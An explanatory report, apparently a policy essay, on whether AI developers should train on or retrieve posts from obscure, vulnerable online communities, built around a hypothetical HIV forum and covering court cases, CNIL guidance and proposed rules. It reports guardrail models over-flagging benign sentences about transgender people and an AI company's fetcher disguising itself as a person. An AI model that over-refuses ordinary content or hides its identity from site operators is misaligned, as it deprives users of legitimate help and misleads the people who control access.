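In the most closely watched case, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that makes image datasets, for copying one of his photographs while building a dataset. The photo agency offering the picture had stated in ordinary language that it did not allow such uses, and the courts had to decide whether that statement was enough to prohibit them.

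A lower court in Hamburg ruled for LAION in 2024 but remarked that a refusal in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, presumably because software can now understand one. The Higher Regional Court also ruled for LAION, on December 10, 2025, but said it was disputed whether ordinary language is enough. It did not tie machine-readability to one particular technology, and the possible forms it mentioned included TDMRep and robots.txt. *Laion AI image scraping row escalates* (Preiss, 2025) reports that Kneschke's refusal failed because it was not machine-readable.

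The court also held that LAION, as a noncommercial research association, could rely on the research exception, which Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* describes as broad and unrestricted. This matters more for an obscure community than the argument about wording because, under this reading, a qualifying research organization could copy the forum's threads into a dataset and publish it even if the operator had validly opted out of AI training. The directive also prevents site owners from excluding the research exception by contract, though they can exclude the general one. A company that later trained on the dataset would presumably need its own exception, but the threads would already have spread.

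Kneschke appealed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled the hearing for September 3, 2026, and had not decided the case by October.

On November 11, 2025, a Munich court read the exceptions more narrowly (LG München I, 2025). It held that a text memorized by a language model counts as a copy under copyright law, and that the general mining exception covers the copying needed to assemble training data but not the training itself. In *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a related case pending before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a Hungarian court asked whether training a language model involves copying at all and whether Article 4 applies to it.

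The Munich reasoning would help the forum member only in the unlikely case that a model had memorized her post.

### The right belongs to the author

Copyright law gives the opt-out to whoever owns the rights in a work, which makes it a poor tool for preventing exposure. Suppose the member writes in another thread that her husband, a bus driver in the same town, also has HIV. She owns the copyright in those sentences. He has never visited the forum but is as exposed as she is, and he cannot reserve any rights because he didn't write the post.

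The GDPR protects him better, because it gives him a claim to protection over sentences about him, whoever wrote them. In the United States he would need another legal ground. He has no contract with the forum, and the claims in Reddit's cases belong to a platform.

Copyright also protects the wording of the post, but not the facts in it. A chatbot could tell a parent that "a teacher on the forum has HIV and takes the ferry to her clinic" without copying any of her sentences. A company can therefore comply with copyright law and still reveal what she wanted to hide.

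The author of a post may not control the opt-out, since on most forums only the operator can edit robots.txt. The Hamburg appeal court attributed an agency's opt-out to the photographer because the agency held a license from him under a contract. An operator whose terms give her a license to publish members' posts could use the same argument. A volunteer operator who never wrote any terms would have a weaker case, and so would a host that opted out on her behalf without telling her.

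### What a member could demand

The table shows how each set of rules applies to the member's own post. The last column applies if the forum still has only its noindex tags.

| Legal route | What she could demand | From whom | What she would need to show | For the forum today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on circumvention | Damages or an order to stop | The company that got past the barrier | A working barrier, and a company that got around it | Fails, because there is no barrier |
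| US contract claims | Little herself, since the operator would have to sue | The crawler's owner | Terms that bind the owner, and a breach | Fails unless the forum has such terms |
| US copyright takedown notice | Removal of a published copy | The site hosting the copy | That she wrote the post | Available if she finds a copy |
| GDPR | Information about what a company holds, and deletion | AI developers and dataset publishers | That the post is about her | Available, at the cost of identifying herself |
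| EU copyright opt-out | That commercial developers not mine the post | AI developers | A valid refusal in place when the company copied it | Probably fails, because noindex does not refuse mining |

A copyright takedown is the most practical option in the United States, as fan writers' notices to Hugging Face showed, but writers can use it only against copies they can find.

If the training data is private, the forum's server log could help to prove that GPTBot fetched the thread, but not that OpenAI kept the text or trained on it.

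## Should AI developers honor an expectation that nobody wrote down?

In many cases, AI developers should honor an unwritten expectation of obscurity. Members of an obscure community have few legal rights they can use, so much depends on what developers choose to do. Often developers can only infer, from how and where people post, who those people expect to read it. They have good reason to honor that expectation when the community is vulnerable and had no practical way to object. The case for honoring it is strongest for chatbots that lead strangers to a thread and weakest for careful research. It fails when a community uses obscurity to hide harm its members do to other people.

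### Norms that come with the setting

The best-known argument that a public page is not open to every use comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Her theory of contextual integrity holds that information carries the norms of the setting where people shared it. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that collecting or spreading information against those norms violates privacy, even in public. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of medical settings, where it is appropriate for people to discuss their physical condition but not their salary.

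The theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the rule under which people share it. In the post about the missed pills, the member tells other people with HIV about her own health, on the understanding that they will use the information to advise her. If a chatbot summarizes the thread for a parent at her school, the recipient and the rule change, even if the wording is the same.

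Online communities often have unwritten norms. One fan artist told Taylor and colleagues that tracing another artist's drawing is taboo, though anyone may trace a "base", a template an artist has posted for tracing. Both drawings are equally public, but the artists expect people to use them differently.

Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), explains how to apply the theory to a new technology. The first step is to find a familiar setting that resembles the new one and treat any departure from its norms as suspect. The second is to ask whether the departure is justified because it serves the setting's purpose or broader moral and political values. The HIV forum resembles a support group in a church hall. Anyone can walk in, but a visitor who recorded the meeting and shared the recording would break the group's norms. A chatbot that sent a newly diagnosed person to the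 forum might still pass the second step, because it would serve the forum's purpose.

Diamantis thinks the theory would be dangerous as a legal rule, partly because its first step allows so many different comparisons. An AI company could compare the forum to a public notice board. Scholars who compare Google to a public library conclude that it should keep searches confidential, but libraries also ask for identification, so the same comparison would let Google demand a driver's license. He also warns that companies can change norms in small steps until people expect the new practice. After another decade of crawling, the practice might no longer violate the forum members' expectations.

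His first objection applies mainly in court, where the side with more lawyers can press its preferred comparison, and he allows that contextual integrity may still be the best theory available. The second also matters outside court, because if developers could appeal to whatever people had grown used to, they could justify a practice simply by continuing it. They therefore have to ask which expectations deserve to be met, a question Nissenbaum herself says a theory of privacy must answer.

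### Posts written before the change

The reliance argument is that many members of obscure communities posted when a stranger needed luck or patience to find them, and AI companies changed those conditions without asking. Hong and colleagues regard gathering scattered pages into one dataset as a loss of privacy, even if every page was already public.

Orrù describes a similar argument about photographs in *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data 'up for grabs'?* People who post a portrait mean to show what they look like, not to share the facial measurements that software can extract from it. The need for special software is evidence of that. By the same reasoning, a forum member who mentions a ferry has not chosen to publish her home town, even if a model can work it out from that.

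Orrù also describes Samaritans Radar, a plug-in that alerted Twitter users when an account they had chosen to monitor showed signs of suicidal intent. It used public tweets, but the charity Samaritans withdrew it within days of launch because of widespread criticism.

Jason Scott of Archive Team, a group that saves websites, took the opposite view in 2011: "If you don't want people to have your data, don't put it online." MacKinnon and Maemura (2024), in *From ia_archiver to OpenAI*, call his position extreme. His advice is reasonable for someone posting today, now that chatbots are familiar, so the reliance argument is weaker for newer posts. But it doesn't help people who have already posted, and a support group that followed it would lose newcomers.

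Developers owe more care to old posts than to new ones, because people wrote the old posts relying on obscurity and can no longer take AI crawlers into account when deciding what to post. That reliance doesn't rule out all change, since every new technology upsets someone's expectations. Search engines upset those of Usenet posters in the 1990s.

### Those least able to object

If developers may use anything that nobody has refused, the people posting have to do the refusing, and many don't know how. Most of the artists in Liu and colleagues' survey had never heard of robots.txt, and people who post on someone else's site usually can't edit its robots.txt file. Nissenbaum (2011) similarly argued in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that clearer privacy notices cannot fix a system that assumes people understand every relevant fact when they agree.

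Better signals don't fully solve this problem either. Bluesky proposed letting users say whether outsiders could use their posts for purposes such as generative AI, and some users took the proposal to mean that Bluesky now approved of AI training. In *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment*, Hingle and Knodel (2025) blame the backlash on how confusing the subject is for ordinary users. They also worry that companies will interpret a missing signal as they choose and keep using posts without consent.

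One objection is that a crawler cannot detect a wish that nobody has stated. The burden argument shows that a site's silence is not consent, but it doesn't show that it is a refusal. Most sites that state no preference are not trying to stay hidden, and many of their owners would welcome more readers. A developer that treated every silence as a refusal would lose access to most of the web.

Developers do have some evidence of the expectation, however. On the HIV forum, the noindex tags suggest that the operator doesn't want search engines to lead strangers to the site, the pseudonyms suggest that members don't want to be identified, and a single thread makes the subject clear. Developers already sort crawled pages by quality and toxicity, and they could look for these clues too.

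Developers would make mistakes in sorting out which communities rely on obscurity. Wrongly including a site is more serious than wrongly excluding one, because a developer can add an excluded site to its next training run but can't easily remove a thread from a finished model. Sorting also creates a risk, because a company that searched the web for communities of patients or abuse survivors would end up with a list of them.

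### One member cannot consent for the others

Asking members for permission to train on their posts would not fully solve the problem, because members also write about other people. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the example of Alice telling Bob something private. If a developer deletes all of Alice's messages, Bob's reply still reveals the secret. Deleting the whole conversation may not help, because Bob may have repeated it to someone else. On the HIV forum, the member who mentioned her husband's diagnosis could consent for herself, but not for him.

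Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly produced for public use. This standard would protect the forum, but it would also exclude a great deal of casual writing whose writers wouldn't mind its use in training. The group argument also goes too far if it means that nobody may publish anything about another person, since that would rule out most journalism and memoir.

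A narrower, more convincing claim is that permission from the operator or one member is not enough where people discuss each other's health. This also weakens the argument that a platform can settle the matter by licensing its users' posts, because users cannot consent for the people they mention.

### The value of an open web

Honoring unstated expectations could restrict access that benefits many people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that automated access helps journalists and researchers investigate discrimination and helps the Internet Archive preserve old pages. EFF (2026) opposes the IETF's work on AI preferences because it would give site operators a veto over these uses and over accessibility tools for disabled people.

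*AI Preferences Signaling* (Badii, Bailey and Levy, 2025), a draft submitted to the IETF, describes how a broad refusal of automated processing could stop a tool that describes web pages to a blind user. Defenses against bots have already kept the 2024 End of Term Archive from collecting some US government websites. ITIF's *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026) adds that AI agents need open web pages to check claims and retrieve facts. A small patient forum, for example, might have the only firsthand accounts of a drug's rare side effect.

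People who object to written preferences have even more reason to object to unwritten ones, because a researcher can't look up what she is supposed to obey. But EFF is mainly worried about publishers protecting their income from advertising and licensing, and a volunteer-run support group has no such income. If a developer voluntarily leaves the group's forum out of its training data, journalists can still read the threads and archives can still copy them. EFF's objection is therefore much stronger against a rule that binds every crawler than against one company's restraint.

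### What models lose

Leaving communities out of training data can also leave models with little information about them. Evidence comes from C4, a dataset whose makers filtered Common Crawl's April 2019 collection and discarded every page containing any word on a list of obscene terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that this step shrank the dataset from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. Only 31 percent of a sample of the removed documents were largely sexual. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed.

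*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a newer paper by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), finds the same problem. It tested four filters for training data, including the C4 word list, and three guardrails (models that screen a chatbot's inputs and answers) on sentences from Common Crawl. The rates in the table are so high because it covers only sentences that at least one filter had flagged.

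| System | Flagged when the sentence mentions cisgender people | Flagged when it mentions transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5 percent | 76.8 percent |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 21.5 percent | 38.1 percent |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 percent | 48.1 percent |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6 percent | 68.3 percent |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 5.7 percent | 3.5 percent |

Two annotators then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the text that the filters flagged. Both were linguistics students, and the sample contained extra cases on which the systems disagreed, so this is not an error rate for the whole web. Similarly, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) found that filtering out harmful text also reduces the representation of vulnerable groups, and *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that open training datasets often underrepresent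 and misrepresent African American Language.

These studies are good evidence against crude filters, but weaker evidence against leaving out obscure communities. A word list also removes novels, news and health advice, whereas a developer that skipped the HIV forum could still train its model on what clinics, charities and people who write openly say about HIV. No study here measures what a model loses when its developer excludes only communities that wanted few readers. The loss from excluding one forum is probably small, but it could be serious for groups such as undocumented migrants, who may write about their lives mainly in obscure communities.

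The filters also do little for privacy. About a third of the sentences that passed all four filters but that Llama Guard judged unsafe were privacy problems. The filters leave these communities less represented but can still let their private information through.

### Inclusion on their own terms, or refusal

People who study or belong to marginalized communities disagree about whether being included in training data is worthwhile. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards participatory speech dataset curation*, favor inclusion if the community is in charge, with queer people deciding what a speech dataset is for, who may use it and how contributors can withdraw their recordings. One reason is that speech recognition may work less well for people outside the gender binary, although the study they cite had only 8 to 86 such speakers per language.

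Their model is StammerTalk, in which AI researchers who stutter built a dataset with an online stuttering community. Members argued for making it public, and a survey found that taking part left people feeling empowered. Another example of this approach is the fan fiction dataset built only from stories whose authors had agreed. All four researchers behind the proposal were affiliated with Meta's AI research lab, which could use such data.

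Many of the queer artists Taylor and colleagues interviewed did not want their work in training data at all, and the researchers conclude that "erasure is only harmful when one wants to be included". They draw on the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who criticizes the idea that more inclusion is always better. Facial recognition that works better on Black faces, for example, may also give the state a better tool for violence against Black people. One artist thought even a model trained with consent might make images that insult others. Most of these artists already disliked generative AI, so other queer people may see this differently.

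A community can agree to or refuse inclusion only if someone asks first. To agree, it must also be organized enough to negotiate, and 300 pseudonymous patients may not have the time or agree among themselves. A developer that hasn't asked should therefore leave the threads out. This respects a refusal and still lets the community offer its text later, whereas collecting the threads first takes away that choice.

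### Training, grounding and research

The strength of these arguments depends on how a post is used. For training, the reliance and group arguments matter most, because the member can't take her post back and her husband never had a say. The danger is usually smaller, since a model is unlikely to repeat a post that appeared only once. The main objection to training on the forum is therefore that nobody asked for permission.

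Grounding exposes people more directly, because a chatbot that finds a thread and summarizes it gives the post new readers within seconds. The objection from contextual integrity is therefore strongest here, but the benefits are also clearest, since the reader may be someone newly diagnosed. The objection is weaker if she gave the chatbot the thread's address herself.

Researchers sometimes honor expectations that nobody wrote down. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of public Reddit posts, had approval from an ethics board, paraphrased every example and left out usernames and subreddit names. The researchers reasoned that people keep some expectation of privacy even when anyone can read their posts. *PETLP* (2025), a guide for AI researchers, quotes the European data protection authorities' ChatGPT taskforce, which asked whether people had intended to make their data accessible to the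 general public "by a clear affirmative action". But Orrù cites a review of 132 articles that analyzed social media and blog posts, and two-thirds of the articles didn't discuss ethics at all.

The case against careful research is weaker because such research doesn't make a post easier to find. The case gets stronger if the researchers publish the threads as a dataset, because anyone can then train on them.

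### Three communities

All four arguments for restraint apply to the HIV forum. Its members showed what they expected, many posted before chatbots existed, few could have set a signal, and they write about each other. Developers should keep the threads out of training data, and chatbots should not retrieve them for strangers who didn't ask for the forum. Researchers could study the forum with the precautions above, preferably after contacting the operator.

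Suppose next that a message board for gay teenagers closed in 2006 and a web archive still holds its threads. The reliance argument is strongest here, because nobody who posted could have foreseen a language model, and no operator remains to add an opt-out signal. But the threads are also a rare record, because formal archives often leave out queer history, as Taylor and colleagues note.

The Internet Archive announced in 2017 that it would ignore robots.txt, saying that the files were written for search engines. MacKinnon and Maemura reply that web archives should never be exempt from following creators' intentions, especially as archives increasingly supply data for machine learning. An archive can meet much of this concern by keeping the threads for historians while refusing to let developers train on them or chatbots retrieve them. Sheppard and colleagues describe a precedent in Databrary,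 a library of videos of children's behavior, which requires users to have ethics training and belong to an institution with an ethics board. The former teenagers never agreed to let historians read their threads either, so an archive should also remove threads when the people who wrote them ask.

Suppose that members of an open forum post the home addresses of women they want to drive off the internet. They use pseudonyms and put noindex on every page, as the HIV forum does. Their wish to go unnoticed deserves no weight, because the information is about the women, who never agreed to share it. Brown and colleagues point out that people sometimes post text to violate someone else's privacy.

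Developers should still keep the addresses out of general training data, for the women's sake. A chatbot that retrieved the threads for anyone who typed in a woman's name would help people harass her, though she might need the chatbot to learn that her address was there. EFF's argument clearly holds for research and journalism, because exposing the forum may be the only way to stop it, and tools for recognizing abuse need examples. HateBERT, one of the filters that Stranisci and colleagues tested, was trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abusive content.

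A crawler that relied only on the tags and pseudonyms would treat this forum and the HIV forum alike. A developer can tell them apart only by looking at what the members post and whom it could hurt.

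## Which rules could protect obscure communities, and what would each cost?

No single rule would protect a community such as the HIV forum from every kind of exposure. The least burdensome useful step is probably for developers to leave out kinds of site likely to hold sensitive posts, such as health forums. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, already recommends this for AI training. Chatbots that retrieve pages need a separate rule, because they can expose a thread that no model has trained on. Excluding sites for being small would work badly, since most sites are small. Most of these rules are only proposals, so estimates of their burdens rest more on reasoning than on evidence.

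### Leaving out sensitive kinds of site

CNIL published guidance on scraping for AI training on June 19, 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Development of an AI system* separates what CNIL considers mandatory under the GDPR from what it recommends. Developers must decide in advance what they will collect, filter out data they don't need, and avoid sites that refuse scraping through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA. They must also delete sensitive data once they know they have it. If they cannot filter it out, they must exclude the types of site that inherently contain it. CNIL also recommends a list of sites to exclude by default, such as health forums, pornographic sites and genealogical databases.

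The HIV forum seems to qualify on both counts. A developer would struggle to argue that filtering was enough, since the privacy filter that Zhao and colleagues tested removed names but left the drugs in patients' records. CNIL also gives a health forum as an example. The forum's operator would not have to do anything, which is a big advantage over opt-out signals.

The duty falls on whoever scrapes the site or has it scraped, not on the site's host. That company must be able to show that its interest in the data outweighs the effect on the people concerned, so CNIL can check by asking for its reasoning. Outsiders have less information, and a developer that published its exclusion list would give them a directory of vulnerable communities. CNIL also suggests that developers publish a list of the sites they did scrape. The operator could then look for her forum's address, and strangers would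 learn nothing from its absence. But if a developer had scraped the forum by mistake, the list would reveal the forum to strangers.

CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (2025) summarizes 62 responses to a public consultation on the draft guidance, 28 from companies and three from civil society groups. Most of those who commented on default exclusion welcomed it and thought it feasible. That is encouraging, but a company can support a recommendation without committing to follow it.

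The mandatory measures met more resistance. Several respondents thought CNIL should require developers to avoid only closed pages, sites that use technical means to refuse scraping, and sites on a central opt-out list. One questioned whether effective filters existed. CNIL replied that developers who can't filter out a category of data must exclude sites that by nature contain it. A civil society group went further, arguing that developers who can't tell sensitive data from the rest shouldn't be allowed to process personal data from the web on a large scale. CNIL maintained that scraping can be lawful, depending on the case.

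The guidance leaves large gaps. Its recommended measures, including the default list, are not compulsory, though some projects may need them to be lawful. CNIL's AI guides had so far covered only the development of AI systems, not a chatbot's retrieval of a thread to answer a question. They also apply only to AI developers, and several respondents objected that other scrapers were not covered. CNIL's *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), the English version of the guidance, says that no law specifically covers scraping yet and that CNIL has called for one.

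### Treating noindex as a refusal

Under this rule, a company that found a noindex tag on a page would keep the page out of training data and chatbots' answers as well as search results. The HIV forum already has the tag on every page, so its operator would not need to learn any of the newer signals.

Chatbots' compliance would be fairly easy to test. A tester could put a unique invented detail on a noindexed page and later ask chatbots about it, much as Seiden and colleagues did. Compliance in training is harder to test, because a model rarely repeats a detail it saw only once.

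Developers could object that noindex was never meant to refuse AI. Operators also put it on shopping carts, sign-in pages and duplicate pages for reasons unrelated to privacy. Developers would lose little by skipping those pages. But CNIL made respect for robots.txt and CAPTCHAs mandatory because they are widespread and clearly express a site's refusal, and noindex doesn't clearly express a refusal of training. A workable compromise would be to treat noindex as refusing training unless the site states otherwise. An operator who wanted to stay out of search but allow training could then add `train-ai=y`.

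A company could abuse the rule by putting noindex on a product recall notice, which would hide it from chatbots as well as search engines. Exempting archives and researchers would limit the damage, and a journalist with the address could still read the page.

The tag also applies to a whole page, but a thread may concern several people. Darous (2026) notes in *S'opposer à la collecte de données par des robots moissonneurs* that existing signals work by page or type of content. There is not yet a way for each person to object to the use of their own data.

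### Excluding sites because they are small

A developer could instead base the rule on obscurity, leaving out sites with few members or few links from other sites. Nobody would have to decide which subjects are sensitive. Common Crawl already maps the links between sites and, according to Darous, takes some of its starting addresses from the major domains on that map. It then follows links for up to four or five steps, so it may reach a forum that a single clinic links to.

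A size limit would exclude a very large number of harmless sites. Suppose a crawl covers 10 million sites, and 8,000 of them are sensitive communities that rely on obscurity. If the rule excludes any site that fewer than 20 others link to, and that covers 80 percent of all sites and 90 percent of the sensitive ones, it would exclude 8 million sites, of which 7,200 are sensitive.

Suppose a developer could also use two other tests. The first is a program that reads each site, recognizing 90 percent of the sensitive communities and wrongly flagging 1 percent of other sites. The second checks for a noindex tag, which 60 percent of the sensitive communities and 2 percent of other sites use. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the tests make their mistakes independently.

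| Rule for excluding a site | Sensitive sites excluded, out of 8,000 | Harmless sites excluded | Harmless sites per sensitive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few links | 7,200 | 7,992,800 | 1,110 |
| Flagged by the program | 7,200 | 99,920 | 14 |
| Few links and flagged | 6,480 | 79,928 | 12 |
| Flagged and noindex | 4,320 | About 2,000 | 0.5 |

For each sensitive site it removed, a rule based on link counts alone would also remove 1,110 harmless ones, including village football clubs, local history pages and blogs in languages with little text online. Adding the link count to the program barely helps, and this would be true however many sensitive communities there were. If 80 percent of all sites are small, knowing that a site is small can raise the odds that it is sensitive by only about a quarter, even if every sensitive community is small.

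The program alone looks like the best choice for training data. It would exclude about 1 percent of the sites in the crawl, and a harmless site excluded by mistake would lose only its place in a dataset. Requiring a noindex tag as well would nearly eliminate wrongful exclusions, but it would miss almost half of the sensitive communities, mostly those whose operators had never set the tag.

A threshold would also be easy to defeat. Someone hostile to the forum could push it over the limit by linking to it from 20 cheap websites. A support group on a large platform could fail to qualify because the platform has millions of links. Member count is an even worse measure, because crawlers often can't see how many people belong to a forum.

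### Keeping information as obscure as it was

Hartzog and Stutzman propose a duty to maintain obscurity, under which people who receive information agree to keep it as obscure as they found it. They compare this to "share alike" licenses, which let people adapt a work if they pass it on under the same terms. Someone bound by the duty could read the HIV forum and discuss it, but couldn't make it searchable, remove its access limits or attach names to its posts.

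The four factors of obscurity give a court definite criteria to apply. A chatbot that summarizes the missed-pills thread for a stranger makes the thread easier to find and understand, so it would probably breach the duty. Training a model on the thread once might not breach it, if the model never reveals the thread's contents.

The duty would be hard to enforce against crawlers because it rests on an agreement. Members could accept it when they register, but a crawler's owner has agreed to nothing, and a site without a login wall would struggle to show otherwise. Lawmakers would have to impose the duty on companies that collect text in bulk. New Jersey offers a precedent for treating bulk access differently. Its Supreme Court ordered Social Security numbers redacted from property records that a company wanted for a searchable database, although anyone could already read the unredacted records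 at the county clerk's office.

Hartzog and Stutzman also want courts to use the four factors to decide whether information deserves privacy protection. In the cases they reviewed, judges tended to treat anything behind a password as private and everything else online as public. For example, a California court held that a woman had no reasonable expectation of privacy in a poem about her hometown that she had posted on MySpace. Under the four-factor test, the court would also have asked whether search engines could find the poem and whether she had used her real name.

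Obscurity could also be a legal remedy. If someone sued a website over an embarrassing article, the parties could agree to keep the article online but block it from search engines. This would harm archives and journalists much less than deletion, but it would work poorly for a story that people are already sharing.

In *Obscurity by Design*, Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) propose tools for companies that build social software, including search blockers, access walls, ways to remove identifying details, protective defaults, and community guidelines. A company that makes forum software could already give every new support group protective settings and warn members who choose a pseudonym they have used elsewhere, but the settings would make some groups harder for newcomers to find.

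They think information that could cause serious and irreparable harm if exposed should have stronger protection than obscurity, such as confidentiality. An HIV diagnosis probably meets that description, so the forum's operator might do better with a login wall and a promise of confidentiality from members than with any duty to maintain obscurity.

### Allowing scraping only in the public interest

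In *The Great Scrape*, Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that mass scraping of personal data should be a privilege, available only to those who can show that it serves the public interest. This would reverse the usual American presumption that companies may collect whatever they can reach. Scrapers could still profit, but their own benefit alone would not justify the collection.

Four principles would guide the decision:

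- **Risk:** scraping should not create an unreasonable risk of harm to individuals, disadvantaged groups or society.
- **Benefit:** the benefits to the public should outweigh the risks and at least match what the scraper gains.
- **Process:** the people who decide should do so openly and fairly, with the affected groups represented.
- **Protection:** scraped data should keep the usual privacy protections unless one of them unreasonably conflicts with another public interest.

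A company would probably fail to justify scraping the HIV forum for general AI training. Solove and Hartzog say that a promise to improve people's health should not be enough without evidence that the scraping is necessary and proportionate. A university studying why patients miss doses would have a better case, particularly if it didn't publish the threads. Solove and Hartzog also suggest exempting academic and journalistic scraping in advance.

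They oppose a complete ban partly because it would favor platforms that already hold huge amounts of data. They also don't want to rely on consent, since people click "accept" without understanding what they are allowing. Both points are persuasive, but it is harder to settle who would decide what is in the public interest. A regulator would have to judge thousands of projects, large companies could afford better applications than graduate students, and a government might decide that scraping its critics' forums was in the public interest. Fixed rules, such as a ban on scraping for facial recognition, would be easier to enforce.

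Another part of their proposal could hurt small communities. They want websites to treat protection against scraping as part of data security, with measures such as CAPTCHAs, bot monitoring and blocks on suspicious addresses. Data protection authorities from several countries have said such measures should be proportionate to the sensitivity of the information. By that standard, a volunteer who runs a forum for 300 people with HIV would have to provide more protection than many businesses. If the law made her liable for a crawler's visit, she might close the forum. Any such duty should take account of a site's resources and fall mainly on platforms and hosting companies.

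### Asking first

Some researchers have asked permission before collecting anything. Johnson and colleagues wanted long fan fiction stories to test how well language models recognize similarities between them. Archive of Our Own has no private messages, so they left comments on the stories they wanted, with a link to an explanation of the project and a consent form. They promised not to train models on the stories and to replace usernames with numbers. Writers could withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

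They collected 90 stories from a site with more than 15 million works. A member of the site's support staff had told them that comments were an appropriate way to ask, but the site later suspended their account for spam, and their appeal failed. When the suspension ended, they chose not to continue, and they concluded that nobody should repeat the process exactly.

Individual consent can therefore produce a small dataset for testing models, but not enough text to train a large model. Requests also become a nuisance if enough people send them. If 50 developers each wrote to every member of the HIV forum, the members would receive a total of 15,000 messages.

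A community could instead decide as a group. Under the framework that Sheppard and colleagues propose for queer speech data, a project first considers who belongs to the community and who might be left out. Members then make the main decisions about the dataset together, while each person chooses how to take part. Sheppard and colleagues have not yet built a dataset this way, and they leave each project to work out which decisions need everyone's agreement. Even StammerTalk, which they praise, fell short of the framework, because its core research team designed the project without the people who contributed recordings.

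Indigenous peoples have developed the best-known version of collective control, the CARE principles for Indigenous data. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles give authority over data to a people and not just to the individuals who supplied it. This works best if the community has institutions that can represent it, whereas the HIV forum has one unpaid, unelected operator.

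The forum could still vote. Sheppard and colleagues describe a planned project on AI and queer mental health that would use several rounds of anonymous surveys to reach agreement, and forum members could do the same. Limiting the vote to older accounts would make it harder for a company or a troll to win by registering new ones. A majority still could not consent for the teacher's husband, who isn't a member, so a vote should be able to permit research under strict conditions but not the release of everyone's posts.

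The easiest option is to honor wishes that people have already expressed informally, as Damie and Cyffers did with Mastodon's #NOBOT tag, since this requires no messages or votes. An ethics board could check for this before approving a university project, but companies rarely face an equivalent check.

### Removing copies

A removal duty would apply after collection, requiring a dataset's publisher to remove text from later versions when a person or site asked and to notify everyone who had downloaded an earlier version. CNIL's recommended safeguards include letting people object before collection. CNIL also included a measure on erasing people's data and guidance on passing requests along to others who hold the data.

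A publisher can notify the people who downloaded a dataset only if it knows who they are. Those who downloaded nyuuzyou's copy of Archive of Our Own could be anywhere, so a duty to notify would require registration for datasets that contain personal writing. Registration would make these datasets less open and earlier results harder to reproduce. Johnson and colleagues reduce the reproducibility problem by numbering each version of their dataset and asking researchers to report which one they used.

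People could also file false requests to erase criticism or other people's work. Requiring proof of authorship would deter this, but it could force a forum member to identify herself. It would be better to let the operator request removal of the whole site and prove she controls it by placing a code on the server, so that no member would have to come forward. Removal would not change models that had already trained on the threads.

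### Verifying crawlers

Refusals would be easier to enforce if sites could tell who was visiting. A rule could require companies to sign each crawler's requests with a cryptographic key, and the site's server would check the signature automatically. This would stop one company's crawler from posing as another's and give site operators good evidence when a crawler ignored their rules.

A law requiring crawlers to identify themselves would not expose a program that poses as a person, as xAI's fetcher did in Chen and colleagues' tests. The law would need penalties for disguising a crawler, and someone would have to investigate.

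Signing could also become a barrier for researchers and archives if sites refused every program that wasn't on an approved list, since whoever kept the list could decide who may read the web by machine. Darous raises a related concern that blocking an AI assistant also blocks the person who sent it. A free, open register that only confirmed identities would be less dangerous than one that granted permission.

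### Limiting what assistants retrieve and reveal

Companies could also restrict what their assistants do with text they can reach. An assistant could refuse to link a pseudonymous account to a named person, or to report a private individual's health, sexuality or immigration status from pages that person did not publish under their own name. It could also avoid retrieving health forum threads unless the user gave it the address.

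Testers could check this by creating fictional people with planted posts and asking assistants about them. They should examine the assistant's searches as well as its answers. An agent may find a name and then withhold it, as some of Wen and Li's agents did, but a user might be able to get the name from the search record.

The rule would block some legitimate work, such as a reporter's attempt to identify the person behind a harassment campaign. Public figures would also claim to be private individuals. Companies could address both problems with exceptions for verified journalists and for people's public roles, but would make mistakes in applying them.

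### The example forum under each rule

The table assumes that the forum keeps its noindex tags, has no login wall, and that companies obey the rule.

| Rule | Is the forum protected? | From which exposure | Cost to researchers and archives | Room for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude sensitive kinds of site | Yes | Training | Low, unless shared datasets follow the same rule | A leaked list identifies vulnerable groups |
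| Treat noindex as a refusal | Yes | Training and chatbots' answers | Low, if they are exempt | Companies hide embarrassing pages from chatbots |
| Exclude small sites | Yes, if few sites link to it | Training | High, because most small sites leave shared datasets | Hostile links push a site over the limit |
| Duty to maintain obscurity | Only if the law binds crawlers' owners | Search tools, summaries and attached names | Moderate, because they can't publish searchable copies | A site uses the duty to silence critics |
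| Public-interest test | Probably | General training and other commercial scraping | Moderate, because they may need approval | Officials favor their own projects |
| Collective consent | Yes, until members agree | Training and research datasets | High, because asking is slow and many won't answer | Fake accounts sway the vote |
| Removal duty | Partly | Future use of known copies | Moderate, because results are harder to reproduce | False requests erase other people's work |
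| Verified crawlers | Partly, if the operator also blocks them | Crawlers that hide behind another company's name | Low to moderate, depending on who runs the register | The register's owner shuts out rivals |
| Limits on assistants | Partly | Chatbots that find threads or name members | Low, though assistants refuse some research questions | Public figures claim to be private |

For this forum, excluding health forums from training and limiting what assistants retrieve would give the most protection with the fewest drawbacks. Treating noindex as a refusal would be a useful backup if a developer failed to recognize the site as a health forum. No rule in the table would stop a former partner who already had the address and ran his own model, and a login wall would stop him only if he couldn't get an account.

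### Objections and replies

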